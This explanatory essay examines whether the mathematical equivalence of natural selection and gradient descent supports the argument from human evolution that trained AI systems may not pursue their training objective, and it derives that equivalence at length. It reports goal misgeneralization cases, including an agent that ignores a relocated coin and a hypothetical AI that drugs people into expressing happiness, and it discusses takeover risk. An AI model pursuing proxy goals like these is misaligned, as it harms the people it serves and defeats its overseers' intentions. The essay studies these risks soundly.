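# What the mathematical equivalence of natural selection and gradient descent implies for arguments about AI risk from evolution

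## The argument from human evolution and the part mathematics plays in it

Natural selection built humans by favouring whatever got more copies of their genes into later generations, yet hardly anyone tries to make as many copies of their genes as possible. Engineers build modern AI systems by a process that also keeps whatever scores well. According to the argument from evolution, those systems may therefore not end up aiming at what their training rewarded.

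Critics reply that evolution and AI training are too different for one to tell us much about the other. Some defenders have answered with a mathematical result showing that, under simplifying assumptions, mutation and selection follow the same average path as gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. The strength of this answer depends on what the argument from evolution claims and which of its steps the mathematics supports.

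### The two processes

Natural selection requires that organisms vary, that they pass on some of that variation, and that some leave more descendants than others. They pass on variation through the genome, an organism's complete DNA, and new variation enters it through mutations, which are mostly copying errors. A gene variant that helps its carriers reproduce tends to become more common. The human genome has about 3 billion letters from an alphabet of four, or roughly 750 megabytes, according to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

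Inclusive genetic fitness (biologists usually just say "inclusive fitness") is an organism's contribution of copies of its genes to later generations, counting its effects on relatives. Counting only its children would be too crude, because relatives carry many of the same genes. A childless woman whose help lets her sister raise two extra children does about as well by this measure as if she had raised one of her own, since each niece or nephew carries about a quarter of her genes and a child carries half. The mathematical models use something simpler, a fitness function, which gives each genome a fixed score, and genomes with higher scores are more likely to be selected.

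A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and a large network has billions of them. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on its training task. For a network that predicts text, the loss is high when it assigned a low probability to the word that came next.

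Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly changing all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights together, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 0$ the loss is 9 and the slope is −6, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the rule moves $w$ to 0.6, where the loss is 5.76, and then repeats. Measuring the gradient on all the training data at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which measures it on a small random sample each time. The individual steps are noisy, but on average they go in the right direction.

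Natural selection and gradient descent are both update rules, which use feedback on the current parameters to produce the next ones. Each has an objective, the quantity it tends to raise or lower. This objective belongs to the update rule, and the resulting organism or network may not pursue it. A goal is what the organism or AI system steers towards, including in situations unlike those that shaped it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) illustrates the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but it isn't pursuing anything.

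### The argument and where it came from

With those terms in place, the argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection shaped humans with inclusive genetic fitness as its objective.
2. Humans do not have inclusive genetic fitness as their goal. They use contraception, for example, and so get sex without the offspring that made a desire for sex advantageous.
3. Training shapes an AI system in a way that resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
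4. So an AI system that engineers train on some objective X may not have X as its goal.

An obvious objection to step 2 is that plenty of people do want children. *A lot of people want kids*, another companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds that sperm and egg banks pay their donors, whereas donors would pay the banks if people's goal were copies of their genes. The page also imagines a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery and brings long life and freedom from illness, and it predicts that most parents would eventually accept it. The first argument carries more weight because it rests on what people already do, while the second is a guess about what parents would do. On this account, sex, fame, power and even the love of one's children are proxies that accompanied reproductive success while selection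 was at work but can stop doing so later.

Step 3 is often left out, but the argument needs it, because facts about humans have no bearing on AI unless training resembles selection in some way. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an essay critical of the argument, describes a common three-step version that goes straight from contraception to AI, with nothing about how training works. The essay objects to the first two steps of that version, calling the claim that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness a technically incorrect shorthand.

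Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument its technical vocabulary. They call the process that shapes a system a base optimizer. If the resulting system itself searches among options for those that score well on some internal criterion, they call it a mesa-optimizer. In their example, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. The inner alignment problem is the problem of making the mesa-optimizer's criterion match the base optimizer's.

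Their machine-learning illustration is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. The two would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. They claimed little for the comparison with evolution, calling it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" in a footnote and warning that it won't hold up under intense scrutiny.

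*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* quotes a later version of the argument, a numbered list of reasons for pessimism that added a claim about timing. According to the list, humans diverged from reproductive fitness only once they had much more advanced technology, not as soon as they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. If AI followed that pattern, a system could look well behaved for most of its development and then begin to misbehave.

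Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison central to the fourth chapter of their 2025 book. *IABIED Book Review* retells it as a story in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects them to care only about genetic fitness, and so to choose food for its nutrients and have sex only for offspring. The other correctly expects a jumble of drives that used to track fitness. Humans go on to invent contraception and sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. Soares used Oreos and Doritos as examples on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat fed our ancestors well, but the small gap between that taste and good nutrition grew large when food technology improved. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes an AI counterpart, a system that was rewarded in training for human approval and later, with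 more power over its surroundings, drugs people so that they express happiness.

By this point the conclusion was much stronger. According to the book, the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

### Three conclusions of different strength

An existence proof in a footnote needs much less support than a near-certain prediction. Writers on both sides tend to conflate three claims that are worth separating.

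The possibility claim is that selection for X can fail to produce a desire for X. One case is enough to establish it, and humans are such a case if steps 1 and 2 are right. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* draws a similarly modest conclusion, that a system produced by selection "might only do what you want while current circumstances persist". For AI, the claim hardly depends on evolution any more, because machine learning has its own examples. *IABIED Book Review* describes one from 2022, in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

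The frequency claim is that selection for X usually fails to produce a wish for X. The human case is much weaker evidence for this claim, because it is only one case. Most organisms don't count as further cases. A plant, for example, isn't trying to achieve anything, as Hubinger and colleagues remark. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist relies on evolution because it is "our only example" of an optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study it closely, even though it can't show how often selection fails in this way.

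Support for the frequency claim has to come from a mechanism instead. The usual candidate, illustrated by the red-door maze, is that many different goals earn the same score during shaping, so the score can't be used to pick out the intended one. Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, similarly paraphrases the book as saying that knowing selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want outside those conditions. Human evolution helps show how often this happens in AI training only as far as the two processes are alike. The frequency claim therefore depends far more on step 3 than the possibility claim does.

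The catastrophe claim is that the failure will be disastrous for humanity. Evolution alone can't support this claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on it alone. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they also hold that human values are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, and that once an AI is powerful enough to be dangerous there will be no second attempt. The human record doesn't clearly support them either. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* observes that humans are an enormous success when measured by copies of their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the proxies have only recently begun to diverge from genetic success and will diverge further as technology improves, which is why the imagined treatment that replaces DNA matters to them. They may be right, but this further divergence is a forecast, so it can't serve as precedent.

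In a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill takes the risk from AI seriously but rejects the claim that takeover by a misaligned AI is overwhelmingly likely. He has put the existential risk from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent, which he regards as high, and he wants the world to have the option of slowing AI development. An objection that defeats the book's conclusion may therefore leave his position untouched, and a demonstration that training sometimes instils the wrong goal would support his worry about as well as it supports Yudkowsky's.

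### Where the mathematics comes in

The dispute over likeness is about step 3. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls evolution a bad analogy for AI training because animals learn through billions of small steps during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and selection only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. Defenders of the analogy can reply that the two processes are formally related. In a model with a fixed fitness function and very small mutations, among other simplifications, mutation and selection move the genome on average in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent does the same with the sign reversed, since it lowers a loss. This is a limit equivalence, meaning that the two processes have the same average path as their steps shrink towards zero. They may still differ in their noise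 and in how they behave when steps are large.

To see how far that reply reaches, write the goal $G$ that a shaping process leaves behind as depending on five things:

$$G = f(U, O, A, E, S)$$

These are the update rule $U$, the objective $O$, the thing adjusted $A$, the environment $E$ in which the shaping happens, and the starting point $S$. Chance plays a part too, so $f$ gives a spread of likely outcomes and not a single one. For the two cases at issue the entries look roughly like this:

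| | Human evolution | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Update rule | Mutation, inheritance and unequal reproduction | SGD |
| Objective | Inclusive genetic fitness, as step 1 has it | Low loss on the training task |
| Thing adjusted | A genome, which guides the growth of a brain | Every weight in the network |
| Environment | Bands of hunter-gatherers | Human-written text and artificial exercises |
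| Starting point | Earlier primates | Random weights |

A limit equivalence concerns only the first row, the update rule. Even a perfect match in that row would settle little, because the same update rule produces very different results when the other entries change. Natural selection has produced plants that have no desires, lions that kill other lions' cubs, and people who adopt children. Gradient descent could train one agent in mazes where all the doors are red and another in mazes where the doors come in every colour, and only the first agent would have any reason to confuse doors with red things.

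The pessimist and the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* disagree about nearly everything, but they agree that the results of training depend on its details. The pessimist grants that the shortest program that does clock arithmetic correctly on all numbers up to a googol (a 1 with a hundred zeros) would probably get larger numbers right as well. But he insists that this depends on one particular search method, set of training examples and set of tests, and doesn't establish a general rule that training for X gives X. The optimist accepts this and argues that engineers who control these details can therefore predict the results and choose their training accordingly.

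Pope's objection mainly concerns the third row. He could accept the whole proof and still say that selection adjusts a genome, that the genome stores nothing an animal learned in its lifetime, and that training adjusts the network itself. So even after proving the equivalence, a defender of the frequency claim must argue that the differences in the other four rows don't matter for the question of goals.

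The pessimists' argument also does not need the mathematical equivalence if a looser similarity is enough for step 3. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that natural selection and gradient descent both "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", and they themselves stress the differences. They write in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that rerunning evolution from about the jellyfish stage would almost certainly not give the same results, and that gradient descent would not produce human friendship or honesty even in a copy of the human ancestral environment.

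## How mutation and selection can amount to gradient descent

Mutation and selection can follow the same average path as gradient descent, even though neither calculates a gradient. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, and selection acts only on the organisms that exist. But a small change that raises fitness survives slightly more often than the opposite change, and these small differences add up to a step along the gradient.

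### One parent and one mutant

The simplest model has a single parent whose genome is a list of numbers $\theta$, much like the weights of a network. The parent divides in two, as an amoeba does. One offspring is an exact copy, and the other has the genome $\theta + m$, where the mutation $m$ is a small random change to all the numbers at once. Only one of the two becomes the next parent. With $F$ as the fitness function, the mutant's chance of winning rises with its advantage over the copy, $\Delta F = F(\theta + m) - F(\theta)$. A convenient choice for that chance is the logistic curve:

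$$P(\text{mutant wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta F}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strict selection is. At $\beta = 0$ every contest is a coin toss, and at a very large $\beta$ the fitter offspring almost always wins.

Two approximations turn this into something simpler. For a small mutation, the change in fitness is roughly the slope times the step, $\Delta F \approx m \cdot \nabla F$ (multiply the change in each number by the slope for that number, then add up the results). And the logistic curve is nearly a straight line around its midpoint, with a slope of 1/4. So

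$$P(\text{mutant wins}) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{4}\, m \cdot \nabla F$$

If the copy wins, the genome stays where it was. If the mutant wins, the genome moves by $m$. The expected change over one generation is therefore the average of $m$ times its chance of winning:

$$E[\Delta\theta] \approx \frac{1}{2}E[m] + \frac{\beta}{4}E[m\,(m \cdot \nabla F)]$$

The first term is zero, because a mutation and its exact opposite are equally likely. For the second term, suppose each number in the genome mutates independently with variance $\sigma^2$. Products of changes to two different numbers then average out to zero, and the square of the change to any one number averages $\sigma^2$. What remains is

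$$E[\Delta\theta] \approx \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{4}\nabla F$$

This is the gradient descent rule with a step size of $\beta\sigma^2/4$ and a loss of $-F$.

A small example shows how mutation and selection can move a genome along the fitness gradient. The genome is a point on a map, and fitness rises by 1 for each unit east but doesn't change to the north or south. There are four possible mutations, each a move of 0.1 in one of the compass directions, and $\beta$ is 4. The eastward mutant then wins about 60 per cent of its contests, the westward mutant about 40 per cent, and the other two 50 per cent. In 400 generations each mutation occurs about 100 times, which gives about 60 moves east, 40 west, 50 north and 50 south. The north and south moves cancel out, and the west moves cancel 40 of the east moves. The remaining 20 moves take the genome 2 units east, which is the direction of the gradient.

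The average step follows the gradient under any rule that makes survival more likely as the fitness difference rises, not just the logistic curve, provided mutations are small and equally likely in every direction. Each mutation has a mirror image on the other side of the gradient direction with the same effect on fitness, so the two survive equally often and their sideways parts cancel. Each mutation also has an exact opposite, and whichever of the two is uphill survives more often. The shape of the curve affects only the length of the average step. If the fitter offspring always survived, for instance, a mutation that helped a little would do as well as one that helped a lot, and the average step would be the same length on a gentle slope as on a steep one.

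### The same result for neural networks

In the peer-reviewed paper *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) proved a counterpart of this result for neural networks. Neuroevolution means training a network by mutation and selection, and their version uses only one network. At each step, the procedure adds an independent random number with variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight and measures the new loss. It always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss. It keeps one that raises the loss by $\Delta L$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, and otherwise restores the old weights. This acceptance rule is called the Metropolis rule.

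The reasoning about opposite mutations carries over. Suppose one mutation lowers the loss by a small amount $d$, so that its opposite raises it by about $d$. The procedure accepts the first every time and the second with probability of about $1 - \beta d$. That leaves a surplus of $\beta d$ in the downhill direction, and averaging over all such pairs gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla L(\theta) + \text{noise}$$

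where $t$ counts the steps. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that its values follow a bell curve, and it has variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight at each step. The step size is twice that of the amoeba model because the Metropolis rule accepts nearly all small mutations, while in the amoeba model about half of them lose to the unmutated copy. Counted per successful mutation, the two models agree.

If $\beta$ is infinite, the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, and the straight-line approximation no longer works. Whitelam and colleagues treated that case separately and found

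$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{|\nabla L(\theta)|} + \text{noise}$$

with half the noise variance. Dividing the gradient by its own length keeps its direction and discards its steepness, so this is normalised gradient descent.

Both formulas are exact only for vanishingly small mutations. Whitelam and colleagues tested whether the match holds for mutations of ordinary size by training small networks to reproduce a sine curve, once by gradient descent and many times by neuroevolution from the same starting weights. Their first network had one hidden layer and 90 parameters, and they accepted only mutations that did not raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path that gradient descent took, but the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. Larger mutations increased the fluctuations. Beyond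 some mutation size, the average also departs from the gradient descent path, and including more runs doesn't correct it.

They repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Averaging the weights of 100 evolved networks gave essentially the same network as gradient descent produced. This agrees with the proof, which doesn't depend on how a network is built. When mutations were a thousand times larger than in the main test, the results of the two methods no longer matched.

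A third test used a single hidden layer of 256 nodes and a finite $\beta$ of 1,000, so the procedure sometimes accepted harmful mutations. Individual runs resembled the path of gradient descent only slightly. The average of 1,000 runs did resemble it, though less closely than in the earlier tests. The gap was largest early in training, when the loss was falling fastest, and reducing the mutations to a tenth of their size narrowed it.

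These are small networks on an easy task, so the tests mainly confirm that the algebra is right and that it applies even when mutations aren't extremely small. Whitelam and colleagues infer something stronger, that networks produced by the two methods will also generalise in the same way, behaving alike on inputs that weren't used in training. That follows if the weights are the same. But in the finite-$\beta$ test, only the averaged network matched, and no single run produced that network.

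In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) accepts the mathematics of this result but considers the result useless to biologists, because the Metropolis rule and its "evolutionary temperature" ($1/\beta$) come from statistical physics, not population genetics. This objection is fair for the noise, which depends on the acceptance rule. It matters less for the average direction, which is the same under any rule that favours the fitter variant, by the mirror-image argument.

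### How much of a step is noise

The size of the noise is easy to underestimate from the formulas. Take the Metropolis version with $\beta = 1000$ and $\sigma = 0.001$. The step size is

$$\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 0.001^2}{2} = 0.0005$$

which is an ordinary learning rate (the usual name for the step size in machine learning). Now give the network a million parameters. A mutation changes each of them by about 0.001, and since the changes are independent, their combined length is $0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1$. The systematic part of the step is 0.0005 times the length of the gradient. The derivation also requires $\beta$ times the change in loss to be small, which with these numbers means a gradient length well below 1. If it is 0.1, the systematic part has a length of 0.00005 and the random part is 20,000 times as long.

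The average path is still that of gradient descent, but seeing it takes a lot of averaging. Averaging over independent copies divides the random part by the square root of their number, so after a single step it would take about 400 million copies to bring the random part down to the length of the systematic part. If the gradient stays constant, the systematic part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number, because random steps partly cancel. Measured along the gradient alone, the systematic part overtakes the random part after about 400 steps.

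At a finite $\beta$, smaller mutations make the formula for the average more accurate but leave a single run just as noisy. Halving $\sigma$ cuts the systematic part of each step to a quarter, so the same progress takes four times as many steps, and over those steps the random part accumulates to exactly the same size as before. Stricter selection does reduce the noise. When the procedure accepts only harmless or helpful mutations, progress per step is proportional to $\sigma$ instead of $\sigma^2$, and a single run gets closer to the gradient path as mutations shrink. This is why the individual runs in the first test stayed near the path and those in the third did not.

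Noise can also change the average path. Over a single step from one starting point, the average change is along the gradient at that point. After many steps the copies have spread out, and the average of the slopes at their positions need not equal the slope at their average position. The two agree if the loss is close to a simple bowl shape across the region the copies occupy, and they may differ where the loss surface is more rugged. Whitelam and colleagues point out that at finite $\beta$ the procedure never settles. Given enough time, it visits every possible setting of the weights, spending the most time where the loss is low, whereas plain gradient descent stops at the bottom of the first valley it enters.

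In a network with many parameters, a random mutation is also extremely unlikely to point along the gradient. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, give a formula for the chance that a random direction falls within a given angle of the gradient, and conclude that even 30 degrees is unrealistic with more than about 100 parameters. By their formula, the chance at 100 parameters is below one in $10^{30}$. With a million parameters, a typical mutation is within about a tenth of a degree of perpendicular to the gradient. Evolution in these models progresses through a very large number of these nearly perpendicular moves, with a slight downhill bias.

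Kucharavy and colleagues argue that this is less of a handicap than it sounds, because many different directions are good enough. In a network with about 10,000 parameters that was learning to recognise handwritten digits, they compared the steps that SGD would take from the same weights using different samples of four images. The most common angle between two such steps was 80 degrees, so with samples that small, SGD's own steps are typically nearly perpendicular to one another. A simple evolutionary method that tried 20 random mutations per step got a similar network past 60 per cent accuracy in 800 steps, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

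The gap in performance nearly closes with longer training. In *Training neural networks using Metropolis Monte Carlo and an adaptive variant*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2022) trained a network of 13,002 parameters on the same kind of digits, accepting only mutations that did not raise the loss. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy, against about 96 per cent for gradient descent. Gradient descent learned faster at first and worked over a wider range of step sizes. In a separate sine-curve task, they measured how the share of acceptable mutations changes with the size of the network. The share fell only about tenfold when the network grew 10,000-fold, from about a hundred parameters to about a million. The share fell much more sharply as the loss got low, since a network that already does well has fewer ways to improve.

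The method failed when different parts of a network needed changes of very different sizes. Whitelam and colleagues fixed this by adapting the size and direction of mutations during training, an idea borrowed from gradient methods. They still found gradient methods considerably faster on networks with tens of millions of parameters. So random mutation can substitute for gradient descent in practice as well as in theory, but it usually needs more steps, which becomes a serious drawback for large networks.

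### What the derivation assumes

The amoeba model rests on six assumptions:

1. Every genome has a fixed fitness score.
2. The genome is a list of continuously adjustable numbers, and the list never gets longer or shorter.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population is a single parent, or briefly its two offspring.
6. Each offspring has one parent, and organisms never exchange genes.

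None of these is wholly true of living things, but relaxing them does different amounts of damage.

The assumption of a fixed fitness function fails whenever the climate changes or a competitor evolves. Each step can still follow the current gradient, but the steps together need not climb any single function. The process then looks more like training a game-playing program against copies of itself.

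Real genomes are written in letters, with nothing halfway between an A and a C, so strictly speaking they have no gradient. The difference in fitness between neighbouring genomes only approximates one. Grimmer replies that the mathematics of quantitative genetics, which studies measurable traits, has always been continuous. In the 1970s, Russell Lande published an equation in which the change in a population's average trait equals its genetic variation times the gradient of the logarithm of average fitness, which is essentially gradient ascent. This reply works well for traits that vary smoothly, but less well for a single mutation that disables a gene.

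Kucharavy and colleagues rely instead on work by the population geneticists John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr. On their account, improvements found by searching through strings of letters follow the same family of probability distributions as improvements in a continuous model, if the search starts from a genome that is already very good. This supports treating the two kinds of search as statistically alike in that situation, but it doesn't show that a string of letters has a gradient.

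If mutations favour some directions over others, the average step becomes a biased version of the gradient. In the preprint of the 2021 paper, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) work this out for weights whose mutations have different variances $\sigma_i^2$. At finite $\beta$, each weight gets its own step size, $\beta\sigma_i^2/2$. A weight whose mutations are twice as large moves four times as fast down an equal slope, and a weight that never mutates never moves. The average step still goes downhill, but no longer by the steepest route. Many standard training methods also give each weight its own step size, so this bias does not take evolution outside the gradient-based family. A lopsided mutation process, in which changes in one direction are more common than changes in the other, departs further from gradient descent, because $E[m]$ isn't zero and the genome drifts in the more common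 direction even where fitness is flat.

With mutations of ordinary size, selection depends on the fitness difference across the whole jump, not the slope at the starting point, so the step follows the gradient only approximately. As the formula $\beta\sigma^2/4$ shows, the size of mutations and the strictness of selection together fix both the step size and the noise. An engineer running SGD can choose the learning rate separately from the size of the data sample, which controls much of the noise.

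Larger mutations can help, too. Grimmer imagines a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, drops to zero at the walls and is higher outside the single exit. If gradient descent started deep in a corridor, it would never move, because the slope there is zero. A population would spread along the corridors by mutation, losing the members that hit the walls, until some of the survivors reached the exit.

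The derivation also works for larger populations if mutations are rare enough that each one either becomes fixed, meaning that every member of the population carries it, or is lost before the next one arises. The whole population then takes the place of the single parent, and the mutant's chance of fixation replaces its chance of winning. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

Kucharavy and colleagues also assume rare mutations but add strong selection, and they model this as a search that tries random changes and keeps the best one. They prove that the result of a search step converges to that of an SGD step as the number of changes tried goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. Their search finds the gradient by picking the best change from an enormous sample, which no real population of organisms or networks could supply, whereas the amoeba model averages many weak preferences.

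When several mutations are spreading at once, their carriers compete, and a single winning genome no longer describes the population. Grimmer handles this for asexual organisms by following the average genome instead. Its change in one generation is exactly the covariance between genome and relative fitness, in other words the extent to which the organisms that leave more descendants differ from the rest. If the population is bunched closely enough together, that becomes

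$$\Delta\bar\theta = V\,\nabla \log F$$

where $V$ is the variation in the population and $F$ now measures how many offspring a genome leaves. The variation acts as the step size, so a population of identical organisms doesn't respond to selection at all until mutation has made its members differ. If the organisms vary more in one direction than in another, they evolve faster in that direction, which is the same bias that uneven mutations produce.

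In this treatment the average genome of the whole population moves without randomness, and noise appears only when tracking a randomly chosen part of the population. A large population therefore provides much of the averaging that Whitelam and colleagues got by repeating their runs. This matters for applying the result to humans, because human evolution happened only once. But Grimmer's derivation still assumes that fitness depends on the genome in a fixed way, apart from chance changes in the environment, and it doesn't include sexual reproduction, which is how humans reproduce.

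### Adding recombination

Sex solves the problem of simultaneous mutations, though it might seem to make things worse because a child's genome is a mixture of two others and not a slightly altered copy of one. Suppose one member of a population acquires a helpful mutation A while another acquires a helpful mutation B. In an asexual population the two lineages compete, and A and B can end up in the same organism only if one of the mutations happens again in the other lineage. In a sexual population, recombination allows a descendant to inherit both, and each mutation can spread or disappear according to its own effect on fitness.

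A second model uses this by tracking only the fixed part of the genome, which is the original genome plus every mutation that the whole population now shares. Other mutations are still on their way to fixation or extinction. The chance that a mutation becomes fixed rises with its effect on fitness, as the single mutant's chance of winning did in the amoeba model. The expected direction of each fixed mutation is therefore along the gradient, and so is the expected direction of the sum of all mutations fixed over any period. The population can be any size and carry any number of mutations at once.

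The model still needs the first four assumptions, and two of them matter more than before. Mutations must be so small that carrying one doesn't change the value of carrying another. Such interactions are common in real organisms. For example, a change to one protein may help only if a second protein has also changed. The fitness function must also stay the same as the make-up of the population changes, or a mutation might never become either fixed or extinct. The standard example is the sex ratio. Parents whose children are of the scarcer sex have more grandchildren, so genes that favour sons and genes that favour daughters can both persist indefinitely.

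The model also adds its own assumption that a gene arising anywhere in the population can, given enough generations, spread to all of it. Otherwise there is no single fixed part of the genome to track. This assumption rules out speciation. Once a population has split into two that no longer interbreed, a mutation can become fixed in one and never reach the other, so the two fixed genomes diverge. The model could then describe each branch separately, but it could not describe the split itself.

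## The dispute over whether this is an equivalence

In mathematics, calling two things equivalent normally means that they match in every respect under the stated conditions. The amoeba model matches gradient descent in the average direction of its steps, but not in much else. Some critics accept the algebra but object to the word "equivalent", because it may lead people to assume similarities between natural selection and SGD that nobody has proved.

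### Noise from data and noise from mutation

The noise in SGD comes from sampling the training data, so SGD is not just gradient descent with noise added. The amoeba model has no data to sample, and its noise comes from the random direction of each mutation and the chance outcome of each contest.

This difference can show up even where the average gradients agree. Suppose half the training examples push two of a network's weights up by 1, and the other half push both down by 1. The average gradient is then zero for both weights. But a sample of ten examples might contain six that push up and four that push down, which raises both weights equally. SGD therefore always moves these two weights together, whereas in the amoeba model they move independently. A mutation that raises one and lowers the other is as common as one that raises both, and neither affects fitness, so each survives half the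 time.

SGD's noise therefore depends on the data. It is large in directions where the examples' gradients differ, and disappears if the network fits every example perfectly, since every example's gradient is then zero. Kucharavy and colleagues credit this noise with helping SGD to generalise, because it leads to weights that are good enough for the entire dataset. Mutations in the amoeba model, by contrast, are equally strong in every direction and never stop.

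Defenders of the model reply that evolution also involves sampling, since each generation faces only one sample of the possible weather and predators. The model's fixed fitness score could stand for an average over many such environments. A more detailed model of evolution would then link some changes together, as SGD does.

This reply works only if many contests share the same environment. For example, deeper roots and thicker leaves might both help a plant in dry years and hurt it in wet years, with the two kinds of year equally common. With one contest a year, a mutant with deeper roots and thicker leaves might win 60 per cent of the time in dry years and 40 per cent in wet years, or 50 per cent overall. A mutant with deeper roots and thinner leaves has no advantage in either kind of year, so it also wins 50 per cent of the time. The two traits therefore still change independently, as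 they would if the weather never varied. But if a drought lasts for many generations, or affects a whole large population at once, many contests favour the same combination and the traits increase together. The reply therefore works for large populations, but not for the one-parent model.

### Step size and biological realism

With a fixed learning rate, doubling the gradient doubles the step that gradient descent takes. In the amoeba model, this is guaranteed only for some survival rules and only on gentle slopes. In the map example, eastward mutants won about 60 per cent of their contests and westward mutants about 40 per cent. If the slope were ten times as steep, the figures would be about 98 and 2. The gap between them would grow from 20 points to 96, so the average step would be only about five times as long.

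Defenders think this matters little, because engineers also use methods that rescale their steps. Adam, one of the most widely used, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. If Adam and SGD belong to the same family, a selection process with uneven steps can too. That is reasonable, but belonging to the same family as SGD is a weaker claim than being equivalent to it.

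Critics also doubt that a contest between one copy and one mutant corresponds to anything biologists study. In biology, selection means that some organisms leave more descendants than others, and fitness measures that difference. The model's fitness function is only a score that affects which one wins.

A more standard model largely answers this doubt. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, derive the same kind of limit from the Moran model of population genetics, in which a population of constant size replaces its members one at a time. As in the large-population version of the amoeba model, mutations are too rare to overlap. Harmful mutations never take over the population, and helpful ones do so with a probability proportional to their advantage. The average change is then

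$$E[\Delta\theta] = \Sigma_m \nabla F$$

where the matrix $\Sigma_m$ records how much each trait mutates and which traits tend to mutate together. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, this is an ordinary gradient step. Its length is also proportional to the gradient, so the objection about step size doesn't apply to this model.

### What happens when steps are large

The objection that the match holds only for vanishingly small steps is harder to answer. Much of SGD's practical value comes from its ability to work with fairly large steps, until they get too large. SGD calculates a step of any size only from the slopes at the current weights, whereas selection across a large jump also reflects curvature, which is how the slope changes along the way.

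Otwinowski and LaMont work out the effect of curvature for a population whose traits follow a bell curve, on a fitness surface with one smooth peak. For a single trait with variance $V$, suppose selection acts for a time $t$ while no new mutations arise. The average trait then changes by

$$\Delta\mu = \frac{g}{\frac{1}{tV} + C}$$

where $g$ is the slope of fitness at the starting average and $C$ is the curvature. When $t$ is small, $C$ hardly matters and the change is about $tVg$, which is a gradient step. When $t$ is large, the change approaches $g/C$. This is a step of Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature in order to jump straight to the estimated peak.

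Take the loss from the single-weight example, $(w-3)^2$, and reverse its sign to make it a fitness. At $w = 0$ the slope is 6 and the curvature is 2, and the peak is at $w = 3$. With a variance of 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| $t$ | Change under selection | Gradient step of size $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 60 |

At $t = 1$, the gradient step overshoots the peak and ends as far from it as it started, while selection has covered two thirds of the distance. But selection can only favour variants that already exist. In this example, about one individual in 740 starts at or beyond the peak, so a small population would probably run out of suitable variants before its average reached the peak. Otwinowski and LaMont note that their formula fails when selection has left only a few variants.

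### Whether the details matter

Critics also consider it unsurprising that the gradient appears in these results. Mutations in the amoeba model favour no direction, and over a small enough distance fitness is close to a straight slope, so only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another. Any method that uses only nearby fitness values has to move along the gradient or in a direction derived from it. By this standard, almost every optimiser counts as equivalent to gradient descent unless it calculates higher derivatives (the rates at which slopes themselves change), as Newton's method does.

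That is a strange way to divide the methods, because those in the same group can differ a great deal. Adam often trains networks much faster than plain SGD, and the two can find different kinds of solution. Engineers keep inventing optimisers largely because such differences matter.

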